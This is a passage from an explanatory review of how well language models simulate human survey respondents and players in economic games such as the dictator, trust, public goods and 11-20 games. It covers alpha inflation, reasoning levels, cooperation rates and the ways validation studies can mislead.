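The models did better at reproducing differences between groups. When the first audit changed only whether a persona was a manager, scores moved by an average of 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46. Changing education moved them by 0.33, compared with a human difference of 0.44, though the human sample included only 15 people with secondary education. Changing gender moved them by 0.06, and the human data show no significant gender difference. But simulated answers vary less than human ones, so even a realistic difference between managers and non-managers probably accounts for too much of their variation.

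For comparison, the audits used a Gaussian copula, a simple statistical model that reproduces each question's distribution and the correlations between questions without processing any language. Fitted to the answers of 163 employees, it scored 0.824 on the audits' overall measure of similarity to the human data, while the best of the 47 text-generating models scored 0.813. The real answers of the other 100 employees scored 0.886. Like other statistical baselines, the copula needs human answers to the same questions. The overall score is too noisy to rank the best models. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared everything with those 100 employees alone, a second sample of 100 real people scored 0.79, below the best model's 0.84.

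Newer models don't do better. In 8 of 10 product lines, the latest release scored lower than the newest one tested in the first audit, and in five of these the drop was larger than chance would explain. Claude Opus fell from 0.79 in version 4.7 to 0.74 in 4.8 and 0.61 in 5.5, although much of that drop comes from the mediation result, the noisiest part of the score. The researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, which may suit newer models less well than older ones. In the first audit, more reasoning helped three of six models and hurt the other three.

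Scales are also easy to score incorrectly. The original version of the first audit reverse-scored the human answers to oppositely worded statements but not the models' answers. Correcting this changed the ranking of the models but not the main conclusion.

### Some evidence that the structure survives

Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, reached a more favourable conclusion. In each of four studies, they had GPT-4o-mini simulate about 300 British adults based on their age, gender and ethnicity. The factor structure of the simulated answers matched that of the human answers in three of the four. In two studies, they designed a new scale using only simulated answers and then gave it to real people, so the model could not have seen the human results.

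In all four studies, the simulated and human answers reached the second level of measurement invariance, with the same factors and equal loadings. Only the two new scales reached the third, which allows comparisons of average attitudes. The distributions and variances of the simulated scores were clearly wrong.

This conflicts with the audits less than it seems to. A model can often identify from the wording which questions belong together, so it can help sort draft questions into subscales. The audits also found this for work performance. Models have more trouble reproducing how strongly the answers are correlated and how distinct the subscales are.

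Cipriani and colleagues also found that their scales worked the same way for simulated men and women. This is only weak evidence that the scales would work the same way for real men and women, because a model that barely distinguishes between the two would pass the same test.

### Why a very high alpha is a warning

A high alpha is usually good in human data because it means the total score contains little random error, but in simulated data it can mean that the model has reduced each person to a single disposition. *Plausible but Not Valid* suggests that a model may take a persona to be "hardworking" and give favourable answers to every question about work, including questions that people treat as distinct. The model may also keep reusing a number it chose early in the questionnaire. The audit didn't test either explanation directly.

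It also attributes the high alphas partly to the narrow range of the simulated answers, but a narrower range alone doesn't raise alpha. Halving every difference between respondents divides all the variances in the formula by four, which leaves alpha the same. Alpha rises when the answers lose variation specific to each question, such as when no simulated respondent finds their job inspiring but exhausting.

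Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė explain this more generally. A regression using eleven facts about an employee predicted people's answers only 1% better than the answer frequencies of other employees did. Most of what connects one person's answers therefore comes from things the persona leaves out, and a model can reproduce the connections only by inventing those things. A text-generating model can do this because it sees its earlier answers as it writes the next one, but it tends to make the connections too strong.

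Decision models, which treat each question more or less separately, produce average correlations closer to the human ones. But what they infer about a person pushes nearly all the answers in the same direction, so the subscales are hard to tell apart. Some also misread negative wording. On "I usually resist new ideas", people averaged 1.86 out of 5, while Microsoft-Decision-1 averaged 3.86.

An inflated alpha can mislead a researcher who pilots a new scale on simulated respondents. If the simulated answers to each pair of questions correlate at 0.7, three questions give an alpha of 0.88, and the researcher might drop the rest to save time. If human answers correlate at 0.4, those three questions have an alpha of only 0.67, and the scale would need six to reach 0.8.

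### Many opinions on one dimension

The same problem affects questions that were never meant to form a scale. The General Social Survey covers subjects as different as religion, work and confidence in banks, and people's answers to most pairs of questions are only weakly related. Park and colleagues measured the average strength of the correlations between answers, ignoring their direction. They also calculated the share of variation explained by the first principal component, the single dimension that explains the most.

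| | Average correlation between questions | Share of variance on the first component |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.12 | 14% |
| Simulated from interviews and survey answers | 0.21 | 24% |
| Simulated from demographic facts | 0.36 | 43% |

With demographic personas, one dimension accounts for about three times as much of the variation in answers as it does among people. Much of that dimension is probably political, since the simulated attitudes also followed ideology too closely. A simulated respondent's view on one subject therefore predicts their views on other subjects far too well. Using interviews and survey answers closed about 60% of the gap on both measures, presumably because they include combinations of views that a stereotype leaves out.

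However, random errors weaken every correlation, so they can make an overly coherent simulation look more human. Of the five kinds of persona in the study, the paragraphs participants wrote about themselves produced the weakest correlations between questions. Park and colleagues attribute this to noise, because these simulations were also the least accurate for individuals.

### Generating whole respondents

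A different approach is to train a model on complete questionnaires. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, introduced a system called FullRespondent-LLM, which works in three steps:

1. One model learns how often people with a given background choose each answer to each question.
2. A second model learns from complete questionnaires, predicting each answer from the person's background and their other answers so far. It sees the questions in random order and then writes 16 candidate questionnaires for each simulated respondent.
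3. The system gives each candidate questionnaire a weight, so that the overall share of each answer matches the first model's estimate, and draws the final respondents according to these weights.

The third step changes how much each questionnaire counts, but not the answers in it. Suppose the second model produces 50% satisfied and happy respondents, 10% only satisfied, 10% only happy and 30% neither. In total, 60% are satisfied and 60% are happy, but the first model estimates 50% for each. The third step multiplies a questionnaire's weight by 0.775 for every "yes" it contains, then rescales the weights to total 100%. The four shares become about 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%. Both totals now match the first model's estimates, and satisfied respondents are still more likely than others to be happy.

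Huang and colleagues tested the system on questions about personal values in the European Social Survey and on a survey of teachers' confidence in their own abilities. The table shows results with Qwen 3.5 9B for personal values that were left out of the training. The last two columns are Jensen-Shannon divergences, and lower is better in every column.

| | Average error in alpha | Error on single questions | Error on combined answers to a scale |
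|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.507 | 0.075 | 0.124 |
| Trained on single questions | 0.363 | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| Trained to answer questions in sequence | 0.084 | 0.044 | 0.047 |
| FullRespondent-LLM | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| One sample of real people against another | 0.007 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |

Training on single questions made the distribution of answers to each question accurate, but alpha was still far off, as in simulation A. Giving the model the earlier answers fixed most of that error but made the distributions for single questions somewhat less accurate. The full system's main advantage here was that it avoided this loss of accuracy. On the teacher survey it improved alpha much more, reducing the error from 0.094 to 0.008 in the equivalent test. In each of 12 combinations of survey, model and test, it had the lowest error in alpha and in the combined answers.

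Training for the values questions used 28,268 real respondents. With 1,000, the error in alpha was still only 0.066, compared with 0.406 for training on single questions. Huang and colleagues also used simulated shoppers to set a price and a stock level. FullRespondent-LLM led to the highest profit, but its lead over the model trained to answer in sequence was too small to distinguish from chance.

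The tests didn't include a large chat model that fills in the whole questionnaire in one reply, as in the Lithuanian audits. There the answers are usually too closely connected. The third step wouldn't correct that, because it adjusts how common each answer is but largely keeps the connections from the second model.

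## Do simulated players choose as people do in economic games?

Unlike survey answers, choices in an economic game determine how much money each player takes home, so researchers use these games to measure generosity, trust and strategic thinking. Game theory predicts what a player who cares only about money and reasons perfectly would do. Real people usually depart from that prediction, and a simulated player can be more selfish or more generous than they are.

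### The games and how people play them

| Game | Rules | Prediction for a self-interested player | Typical human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | One player divides a sum with another, who has no say | Keep everything | Give away about 28% |
| Ultimatum | One player proposes a division; if the other rejects it, both get nothing | Offer as little as possible, accept any positive offer | Offer about 40%, often reject offers below 30% |
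| Trust | A sender passes on part of a sum, the researcher triples it, and the receiver may return some | Send nothing, return nothing | Send about 50%, return about 37% of the tripled amount |
| Public goods | Group members put tokens in a shared pot that pays out to everyone | Contribute nothing | Contribute about 38% on average, starting near half and then declining |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Two players each choose to cooperate or defect | Defect | Cooperate about 37% of the time in a single round |
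| Two-thirds beauty contest | Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the closest to two thirds of the average wins | 0 | About 37 |
| 11-20 money request | Two players each request 11 to 20 shekels, with a bonus for asking for one less than the other | A mix of 15 to 20 | Mostly 17 or 18 |

Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) collects most of these human averages from earlier reviews. The rejection threshold comes from Teo's *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), and the dictator figure comes from a 2011 meta-analysis by the economist Christoph Engel.

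An offer of 40% in the ultimatum game may be prudent rather than generous, because a low offer risks rejection. People give less in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject the offer. In the trust game, trusting barely pays, because the sender gets back 37% of three times the amount sent, or $1.11 for each dollar.

Public goods games set the individual's interest against the group's. In a common version, four players get 20 tokens each per round, and every token a player puts in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But a player who keeps everything while the other three contribute fully ends with 44. The prisoner's dilemma poses the same conflict between two people. In Affonso's version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one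 defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

The beauty contest measures how many steps ahead people think. If everyone picked at random, the average would be 50, so a player who expects that should pick 33. A player who expects others to pick 33 should pick 22, and the next step is 15. Repeating this reasoning forever leads to 0. Researchers call these steps reasoning levels, and a level 0 player doesn't think strategically.

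### Reasoning levels in the 11-20 game

The economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the 11-20 game in 2012 to measure these levels more cleanly. Each player receives the amount they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. The obvious safe request is 20, which is level 0. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19 (level 1), a player who expects 19 should ask for 18 (level 2), and so on.

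No single number can be the solution, because the other player could always undercut it. The game-theoretic solution, called the Nash equilibrium, is a mix of requests that all earn the same on average. Asking for 20 always earns 20. Asking for 19 earns 19 plus a bonus of 20 if the other player asks for 20, so it also earns 20 on average only if

19 + 20 × P(other asks for 20) = 20

which gives a probability of 5%. The same calculation for 18 gives a 10% chance that the other player asks for 19. Continuing down gives 15% for 18, 20% for 17 and 25% for 16. The remaining 25% goes to 15. Asking for 14 would then earn only 19 on average, so the mix stops there.

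The table compares this mix with the requests of Arad and Rubinstein's 108 students, as Manning and Horton (2025) report in *General Social Agents*. The last row shows what each request would have earned on average against those students.

| Request | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning level | 6–9 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0% | 25% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
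| People | 13% | 1% | 6% | 32% | 30% | 12% | 6% |
| Average earnings against these people | 14.2 or less | 16.2 | 22.4 | 23.0 | 20.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |

People most often requested 17, which was also the most profitable request. Playing well against people requires predicting their choices accurately, which the equilibrium doesn't do.

### How deeply do models reason?

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) had eight models play the 11-20 game 1,000 times each, at first without a persona. GPT-4 chose 19 every time. Claude 3 Opus almost always chose 19, and Claude 3 Sonnet almost always chose 20. GPT-3.5's choices varied more than people's but averaged 15.5, well below the human average of about 17. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between GPT-4's choices and people's was 0.50, out of a maximum of 0.69.

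The usual remedies did little to make the models' requests more human. GPT-4 still requested 19 when it reasoned step by step, and switched to 20 when asked in Chinese. When Gao and colleagues put example answers in the prompt, the models' requests clustered around the examples. They also recruited 143 Americans to play and gave the models these people's demographic details, but the simulated requests didn't become more varied or more human. This isn't surprising, since age and income reveal little about how many steps ahead someone thinks.

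Only a copy of GPT-4o produced a distribution that the researchers couldn't distinguish from the human one, and it had been trained on the 108 human answers themselves, so its success is weak evidence about any other game. Centaur, a model trained on data from many psychology experiments, came closer than the eight ordinary models, but its distribution still differed detectably from the human one.

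A model can match people more closely in one version of a game than in another, even if it makes the same choice in both. GPT-4 chose 19 in the basic game and in two variants. In the cycle version, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. In the costless version, any request below 20 guarantees 17 shekels. The share of people who chose 19 rose from 12% in the basic game to 47% in the cycle version and 40% in the costless one. A researcher who tested only the cycle version would have found that GPT-4 makes the most popular human choice, and might have concluded that it understands how people reason.

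Some of the models' explanations got the rules wrong. Claude 3 Opus, for example, sometimes claimed that asking for 20 would win the bonus if the other player asked for 19. Such explanations may not describe how the model reached its answer, but they suggest that at least some of the choices didn't come from strategic reasoning of any depth. The same models could recite the rules of the beauty contest, an older game, in 75% to 100% of attempts, whereas almost none could recite those of the 11-20 game. Good play in the beauty contest may therefore come partly from having read about it.

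In the beauty contest, models err in the other direction. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that models tested by Alekseenko and colleagues (2025) guessed around 18, while people averaged 37. A guess of 18 lies between levels 2 and 3, and is too low to do well against typical people, because two thirds of 37 is about 25. No single adjustment would correct the models in both games, since they reason further than people in this one and less far in the other, even though both test the same skill.

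Players' choices also depend on what they believe about their opponents. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) found that people choose lower numbers in the beauty contest when playing against language models than against other people. A prompt that mentions only "another player" leaves it unclear whether the opponent is a person or a language model.

### Sharing and trust

Early results on sharing were encouraging. Mei and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 88,595 people who had played games on an online platform called MobLab, including the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. According to Teo's review, they found the models "statistically indistinguishable from a random human" on average, though somewhat more generous and cooperative. This standard is lenient because a model that always makes a typical choice can meet it without reproducing the variation among people,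 some of whom share half while others share nothing.

Other studies from the period found larger gaps. Brookins and DeBacker (2023) reported that GPT-3.5 divided money more fairly than people do in the dictator game and cooperated 65% of the time in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for people. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reported that models tend to reject low offers in the ultimatum game, as people do, unless the prompt tells them to act as purely rational maximisers.

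The interview study by Park and colleagues is the most informative about individual players. Its participants played the dictator game, both roles in the trust game, a public goods game and a prisoner's dilemma, and could earn a bonus of up to $10 depending on their choices. Claude Opus 5.5 then predicted each person's choices, which the researchers scaled from 0 to 1.

| | Average error |
|---|---|
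| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| Sample average for everyone | 0.28 |
| Demographic facts | 0.27 |
| Self-written paragraph | 0.27 |
| Survey answers | 0.29 |
| Interview | 0.28 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| Same people two weeks later | 0.21 |

None of the five personas predicted people's choices meaningfully better than using the sample average for everyone, and the differences between personas were small enough to be chance. The correlation between simulated and human choices was even lower for personas built from surveys and interviews (0.45 to 0.50) than for those built from demographics or a short paragraph (0.56 and 0.57). People's own choices two weeks apart had a correlation of 0.90, so better predictions were possible.

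Park and colleagues attribute the failure to hyper-rationality, meaning that simulated players favour the choice that earns them the most money too strongly. On their measure of hyper-rationality, the participants scored 0.013, simulations from demographics scored 0.042, and simulations from interviews and survey answers scored 0.043. On each of the study's other seven distortions, the simulations from interviews and survey answers closed roughly half or more of the gap between simulations and people.

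One possible reason is that an interview shows what people value but not how they act on it when money or their reputation is at stake. Park and colleagues suggest adding questions about how a person would split money with someone else, or records of what the person has done. Both are closer to the choices in the games, and in the survey part of the study, it mattered a great deal how closely a persona related to the question.

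Training a model on other participants' choices didn't solve the problem either. A trained version of Qwen 3.5 27B had an error of 0.24 with interviews and survey answers, and 0.25 with demographics alone. Both errors were lower than the error from predicting the sample average, but the model gave nearly everyone the same answer. A constant answer can beat the average because the median, not the mean, minimises absolute error. Training also reversed the bias, so the simulated players now contributed too much.

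### What happens over repeated rounds

When people play a public goods game repeatedly, contributions usually fall. Many players contribute if others do, but they give a little less than the rest of the group. If everyone contributed 90% of the previous round's average, an average contribution of 10 tokens in the first round would fall below 4 by the tenth.

Teo's experiment tested whether models reproduce this decline. It ran Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in 360 combinations of size, temperature, wording and other settings. It compared them with 96 people in St. Gallen, Switzerland, whose contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. At every model size, average simulated contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round. Simulated contributions fell in only a few combinations, all of which used the 3-billion-parameter model with competitive wording, and the steepest drop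 was 0.63 tokens a round.

When Teo told the largest model the other players' average contribution and asked it to respond, its answers were fairly human. It contributed 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token from the others, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for people who cooperate conditionally. Yet contributions didn't decline in the actual game. Perhaps the simulated groups, made of copies of one model, had no determined free-riders to pull the average down. Teo instead argues that the model recalls a level of cooperation that fits the type of game and sticks to it. In support of this, the largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but generally didn't contribute less when the prompt announced the final round. We can't tell from behaviour alone what happens inside the model, and these are small models by current standards.

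*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds, either with one fixed partner or with changing partners. People cooperated much more with a fixed partner, who could reward or punish them later.

| | Fixed partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
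| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini MoE | 28.0% | 50.0% |

Falcon 7B also cooperated more than 87% of the time in both conditions. Llama 3.1 8B, like Phi, cooperated more with changing partners, the opposite of what people do. Phi's 28.0% almost exactly matches the human rate in the other condition.

The high cooperation rates may partly reflect the order of the options rather than a willingness to cooperate. To avoid mentioning the prisoner's dilemma, Gao and Raffo called the choices blue and yellow, and their prompt listed blue, the cooperative choice, first. A model that favours the first option would therefore appear to cooperate every time. Small models often have such preferences in surveys, and randomly swapping the colours would have shown whether one explained Qwen's perfect record. The study also has only 100 rounds per model in each condition and no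 significance tests.

Affonso did randomise the labels, in a much larger study of 25 models from seven developers playing 38 games. The models had no personas, so the results show their default behaviour, not how well they simulate people. In ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso compares these rates with a human rate of 37%, but that figure is for a single round. The 56.1% rate for people with fixed partners is probably a fairer comparison. By that standard, Claude looks less unusual and GPT-5 Nano looks more unusual.

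Some differences appear in the last round but not in the overall cooperation rates. A selfish player has no reason to cooperate in the last round, because the other player can't retaliate. If both players know this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. People don't fully follow this logic, and 10% to 20% typically still cooperate in the last round.

| | First round | Last round |
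|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% or more | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 3% | below 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56% of the time overall, about the same as people with fixed partners. But its cooperation rate stayed above 54% through round nine, and then it always defected, which a real group of people wouldn't do.

Cooperation also changed sharply between model generations, rising from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash but falling from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. Evidence that one version plays like people therefore doesn't show that its successor will. Rates in coordination games varied much less, falling between 62% and 85% for all 25 models.

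### Why models can be both too generous and too selfish

At least two influences seem to push models in opposite directions. Post-training encourages polite, helpful and fair behaviour. In Teo's public goods experiment, the post-trained models started with higher contributions than the base models. But models also learn from textbooks that solve these games and explain why a rational player defects. Which influence is stronger can depend on the model, the game and the wording of the prompt.

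A lack of variety among simulated players then exaggerates the result. Human groups include both generous and selfish players, so their average falls somewhere in between. If a model makes the same choice for every simulated player, the average equals that choice. This uniformity, which also affects simulated survey answers, can make one simulated group far too kind and another far too ruthless.

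Teo's review proposes a simpler account, in which human choices equal the textbook solution plus a correction for people's limited ability to calculate, and models give only the textbook solution in well-known games. This fits the low guesses in the beauty contest but not the prisoner's dilemma, which is also well known and in which several models cooperate more than people do. The review also groups "fair", "cooperative" and near-equilibrium results as one consistent pattern, but in sharing games fairness departs from equilibrium.

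Reasoning training rewards models for working through problems to a correct answer, so it might favour the textbook solution. Some evidence supports this. Kitadai and colleagues (2024) found that as models' reasoning ability increased, ultimatum games between simulated players moved closer to the theoretical solution and further from human results. Teo also cites two 2025 studies, by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, in which reasoning models contributed less to public goods.

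But better reasoning doesn't always mean more selfish play. In Affonso's data, a model's developer was a better predictor of cooperation than its reasoning ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without its thinking mode and 26.5% with it. Anthropic's most capable models cooperated about 70% of the time and its cheaper Haiku models about 40%. Reasoning probably helps a model find the selfish solution, while the rest of its training affects whether the model chooses it.

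A model's default behaviour may also be a poor guide to how it plays when simulating someone else. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most cooperative of Affonso's 25 models, but when Park and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate real Americans, it leaned towards selfish choices. The model versions and games differed too, so the persona may not explain the difference.

### Prompts based on a theory of behaviour

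If demographic facts don't tell a model how people reason in a game, a researcher could describe the reasoning itself. Manning and Horton's method does this in four steps:

1. Choose a theory that should explain behaviour in both the games with human data and the new games.
2. Write a set of prompts that describe different types of player according to the theory.
3. Find the mix of these prompts that best matches human choices in one game.
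4. Check the mix on a related but different game before using it on new ones.

The last step guards against prompts that fit one game by accident. Suppose people offer $6 to $9 out of $20 in a dictator game. The prompts "You randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9" and "You are self-interested but fair" might both reproduce those offers. Only the second prompt makes sense when there is only $5 to divide.

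For the third step, let P be the human distribution and Pᵢ the distribution of choices that the model produces with prompt i. The method looks for the weights wᵢ that minimise

distance(P, Σᵢ wᵢPᵢ), with all wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

Manning and Horton applied this to the 11-20 game with GPT-4o. Nine of their ten prompts described players with different reasoning levels or habits, and the tenth told the model that it was *Homo economicus*. The best mix gave 47% of the weight to a player who varies between levels 1 and 3 and 34% to one who varies between levels 0 and 5. Most of the rest went to a player who picks low numbers at random. *Homo economicus* got no weight.

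They measured the match with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and has no upper limit. It becomes very large when people often choose an option that the model almost never chooses.

| | GPT-4o without instructions | Mix of reasoning levels |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game (used to find the mix) | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Costless version | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| Cycle version | 0.95 | 0.28 |

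Prompts with no connection to strategic reasoning did much worse. Given a list of historical figures, the procedure put 89% of the weight on Julius Caesar and still matched people's choices poorly. A set of prompts that each told the model to pick a particular number matched people's choices in the basic game perfectly but did worse than plain GPT-4o on both variants.

The researchers then wrote four new games with smaller ranges of numbers and recruited 955 people to play them. The mix's error was 53% to 73% lower than plain GPT-4o's. In two of the games, the mix even predicted the new players' choices better than Arad and Rubinstein's human data did. The original students and the new online participants evidently played differently, so human data from a similar game aren't always the best predictor.

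For the final and most demanding test, Manning and Horton defined 883,320 variations of the game, some competitive and some cooperative, and drew 1,500 at random. After exclusions, 4,249 people had played 1,490 of them, about three per game. Because the games were drawn at random, the average results apply to the whole collection. The table shows how much more probability the mix gave to people's actual choices than each alternative did, as a geometric average.

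| Alternative | Probability ratio in favour of the mix | Games in which the mix predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without instructions | 1.54 | 72% |
| Cognitive hierarchy model | 1.48 | 64% |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 | 62% |
| Even split between all options | 1.22 | – |

The cognitive hierarchy model is an established theory in which players at each reasoning level respond to a mix of players at all lower levels. For every method except this model and the even split, the researchers assumed that players choose at random 20% of the time, so that one unexpected choice wouldn't ruin a prediction.

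The even split in the last row gave people's choices 1.26 times as much probability as plain GPT-4o did (1.54 divided by 1.22), and it also beat the two theories. Some of the mix's advantage over plain GPT-4o therefore comes from making more varied choices. But the mix still beat the even split, so it contained information about what people would do. Its most likely choice was right for 24% of players, compared with about 9% for a random guess.

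This is good evidence that a description of how people reason can carry over to new games, at least within one family of games. Manning and Horton report that a similar approach also reduced errors in games about sharing money. But the approach requires a theory that suits the new game, and it predicts how a group's choices will be divided, not what each person will choose. Manning and Horton preregistered the experiments, except for the comparison with the cognitive hierarchy model, which they added later. Both have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, a company that makes simulation software.

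### Can unpaid choices stand in for paid ones?

Economists pay participants because people may act differently when nothing is at stake. In a 1994 experiment, Robert Forsythe and colleagues found that people gave away more in the dictator game when the money was hypothetical, but that payment made little difference to offers in the ultimatum game. A language model isn't paid in any meaningful sense, so all its choices are hypothetical.

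This matters less if the model's task is to predict a person, because a model can predict paid choices without being paid. It is harder to know which behaviour the model is predicting, since its training text includes results from paid experiments but also much discussion of what people would or should do. If a simulated dictator gives away more than people do in paid experiments, the model may have misjudged how generous people are, or it may have correctly predicted what they would say without money at stake.

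Researchers could separate these explanations by having one group of people play for money and another play the same game hypothetically, then checking which group the simulation resembles. Park and colleagues compared their simulations only with people who played for money. The simulations leaned towards selfish choices, which one wouldn't expect if the model had simply copied people's generosity in hypothetical games.

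Telling a model to maximise its points differs from paying a human participant, because the instruction sets the model's goal, while a paid participant can still care about fairness or the other player. Gao and Raffo combined this instruction with a statement that the player was a human with limited ability to calculate, which makes the results harder to interpret. A prompt that gave the stakes and rules as participants saw them, without setting a goal, would match the human experiment more closely.

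Manning and Horton's results show that unpaid simulated players can at least partly predict the choices people make for money. In the test with 1,500 games, they paid a random 1% of participants a dollar for each point, an average of $23. The simulated players received nothing, but their choices predicted those of the human players better than the equilibrium did.

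## How can a validation study mislead?

Most of what we know about simulated respondents comes from validation studies, which compare simulated answers with human ones. Even an accurate comparison can give a false impression of how well the simulation would do on questions nobody has asked people yet, which are usually the ones that matter.

### Contamination

If the human results used to test a model were in its training data, the model can repeat the finding without being able to predict people. Peng and colleagues found a likely example in one of their 19 studies. They gave 600 people and their digital twins two choices, each with a default option. The first was a classic organ donation question in its original wording, in which some participants were donors unless they opted out and others weren't donors unless they opted in. The second was a choice between a cheap energy supplier and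 a green one, taken from a published experiment but with the company names changed. In both original experiments, people tended to stay with the default.

| | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Organ donation, original wording | No significant default effect | Strong default effect |
| Green energy, new company names | Strong default effect | No significant default effect |

When donation was the default, 88% of the twins chose to be donors, compared with 61% of the people. The twins behaved like the participants in the published experiment, so a study that compared them only with the published result would have counted this as a success. Two tasks provide little evidence, though, and the energy task was only slightly new.

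Writing new questions doesn't rule out contamination, because a new question can still test a well-known finding. Earlier research found that reminding people about accuracy makes them better at sharing true political headlines rather than false ones. When Peng and colleagues tried this with entertainment news, the reminders helped people's digital twins but not the people themselves. The twins' answers may reflect the earlier finding in the model's training data. Peng and colleagues also suggest that the appeal of entertaining stories doesn't influence the twins, which would produce the same pattern without contamination.

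Another option is to use human data collected after the model's training ended. This prevents the model from memorising the exact results, but many opinions change slowly, so a model trained on last year's poll may still roughly predict this year's results. Developers of the largest commercial models usually publish a cut-off date but not the training data, as Hullman and colleagues point out, so outsiders can't check for overlap.

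The strongest test is to record the predictions before the human results exist, as Verasight did for the Senate elections. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) applies this approach to questionnaire testing. Such tests are still uncommon. In a review of 53 studies that Hullman and colleagues cite, only one tested a model on new scenarios and compared its predictions with human forecasts. Each test also works only once, because later models may train on the published results.

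### Choosing among many set-ups

Anyone who builds a silicon sample has to choose a model, a temperature, a prompt and the facts in each persona. If they try enough combinations, one will probably match the human data by luck.

*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) tested 252 set-ups on data from 85 people. The set-ups differed in the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, how much demographic information it received, and whether it saw the questions together or separately. In the human data, belief that the world is just correlated at 0.26 with a measure of racial preference. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The most accurate set-up used GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 and gave 0.24, which looks like an excellent match, but raising the temperature to 1.5 changed the result to −0.18.

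Some of this disagreement comes from the small human sample. When Cummins repeatedly split the 85 people into two halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, while the typical simulation error was 0.26. So an average set-up came about as close to the human correlation as another small group of people would. But the set-up that beat the human benchmark most often gave the model no demographic information, so it can hardly have succeeded by simulating those particular people.

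Cummins then repeated, with 500 people, part of Argyle and colleagues' original work on silicon samples. The model had to predict each of 11 facts about a person, such as their education or vote, from other facts about them. Cummins then compared the strength of the association between each pair of facts in the simulated data and the human data. In Argyle and colleagues' simulation, these associations had a correlation of 0.72 with the human ones. Of Cummins's 66 set-ups, 53 gave usable results, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.84.

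GPT-3.5 Turbo at temperature 1.5, with full information about each person, did best on this task. In the first study, it did better than only about a quarter of the set-ups at estimating the correlation. A researcher therefore can't rely on the set-up that worked best in someone else's paper.

The main safeguard is to choose the model, prompt, settings and measure before seeing how well the simulation matches human answers, ideally in a public preregistration. This prevents researchers from picking whichever set-up gives the best match, but the one they commit to may still be unrepresentative. Cummins therefore recommends also reporting the results of every plausible set-up.

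Researchers can tune a simulation's set-up on one part of the human data and test it on the rest. When Cummins did this with the 85 people, the chosen set-up's error in the correlation was 0.003 on the first half and 0.381 on the second. With the 500 people, the match fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. Tuning needs a reasonably large human sample, which reduces the savings from simulating people.

### Mistaking stability for accuracy

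Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr tested whether a simulation that gives the same result every time is as trustworthy as it can seem. Their research centre's blog, CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, summarises the study in *Consistently Wrong* (2026). The researchers ran a survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, with three human samples and 21 synthetic data sets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The table shows the average share of consistency checks that each kind of sample passed across the waves.

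| | Consistency across waves |
|---|---|
| Simulated respondents generated in one batch | 0.59 |
| Simulated respondents generated in sequence | 0.75 |
| Varied personas first, then a larger sample | 0.86 |
| People | 0.87 |

The best method was almost as consistent as the human samples. But agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, and the more elaborate methods improved agreement much less than they improved consistency. The two can differ because a model that repeats the same error every week still passes a consistency check. Variance compression may even help it pass, since answers that barely vary are easy to reproduce.

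A validation result may stop holding without the researcher noticing, because a company can change the model behind a product's name. In their 2024 study of feeling thermometers, Bisbee and colleagues gave ChatGPT the same prompt three months apart and got significantly different results.

Researchers can reduce this problem by using a dated version of a model, or an open-weight model whose files they can keep. If they switch to a newer version, they need to validate it again. An upgrade can make a simulation worse, as happened with several models in the Lithuanian questionnaire audits.

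### Does past success carry over to a new study?

Suppose a simulation avoids all these problems and matches people well in several past studies. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers still can't treat its answers as human answers in a new study. They rely on two conditions from Ludwig and colleagues (2025).

A validation study can mislead if the model's training data include any of the scenarios to which the researcher wants to generalise, because the model's accuracy on familiar scenarios may overstate its accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

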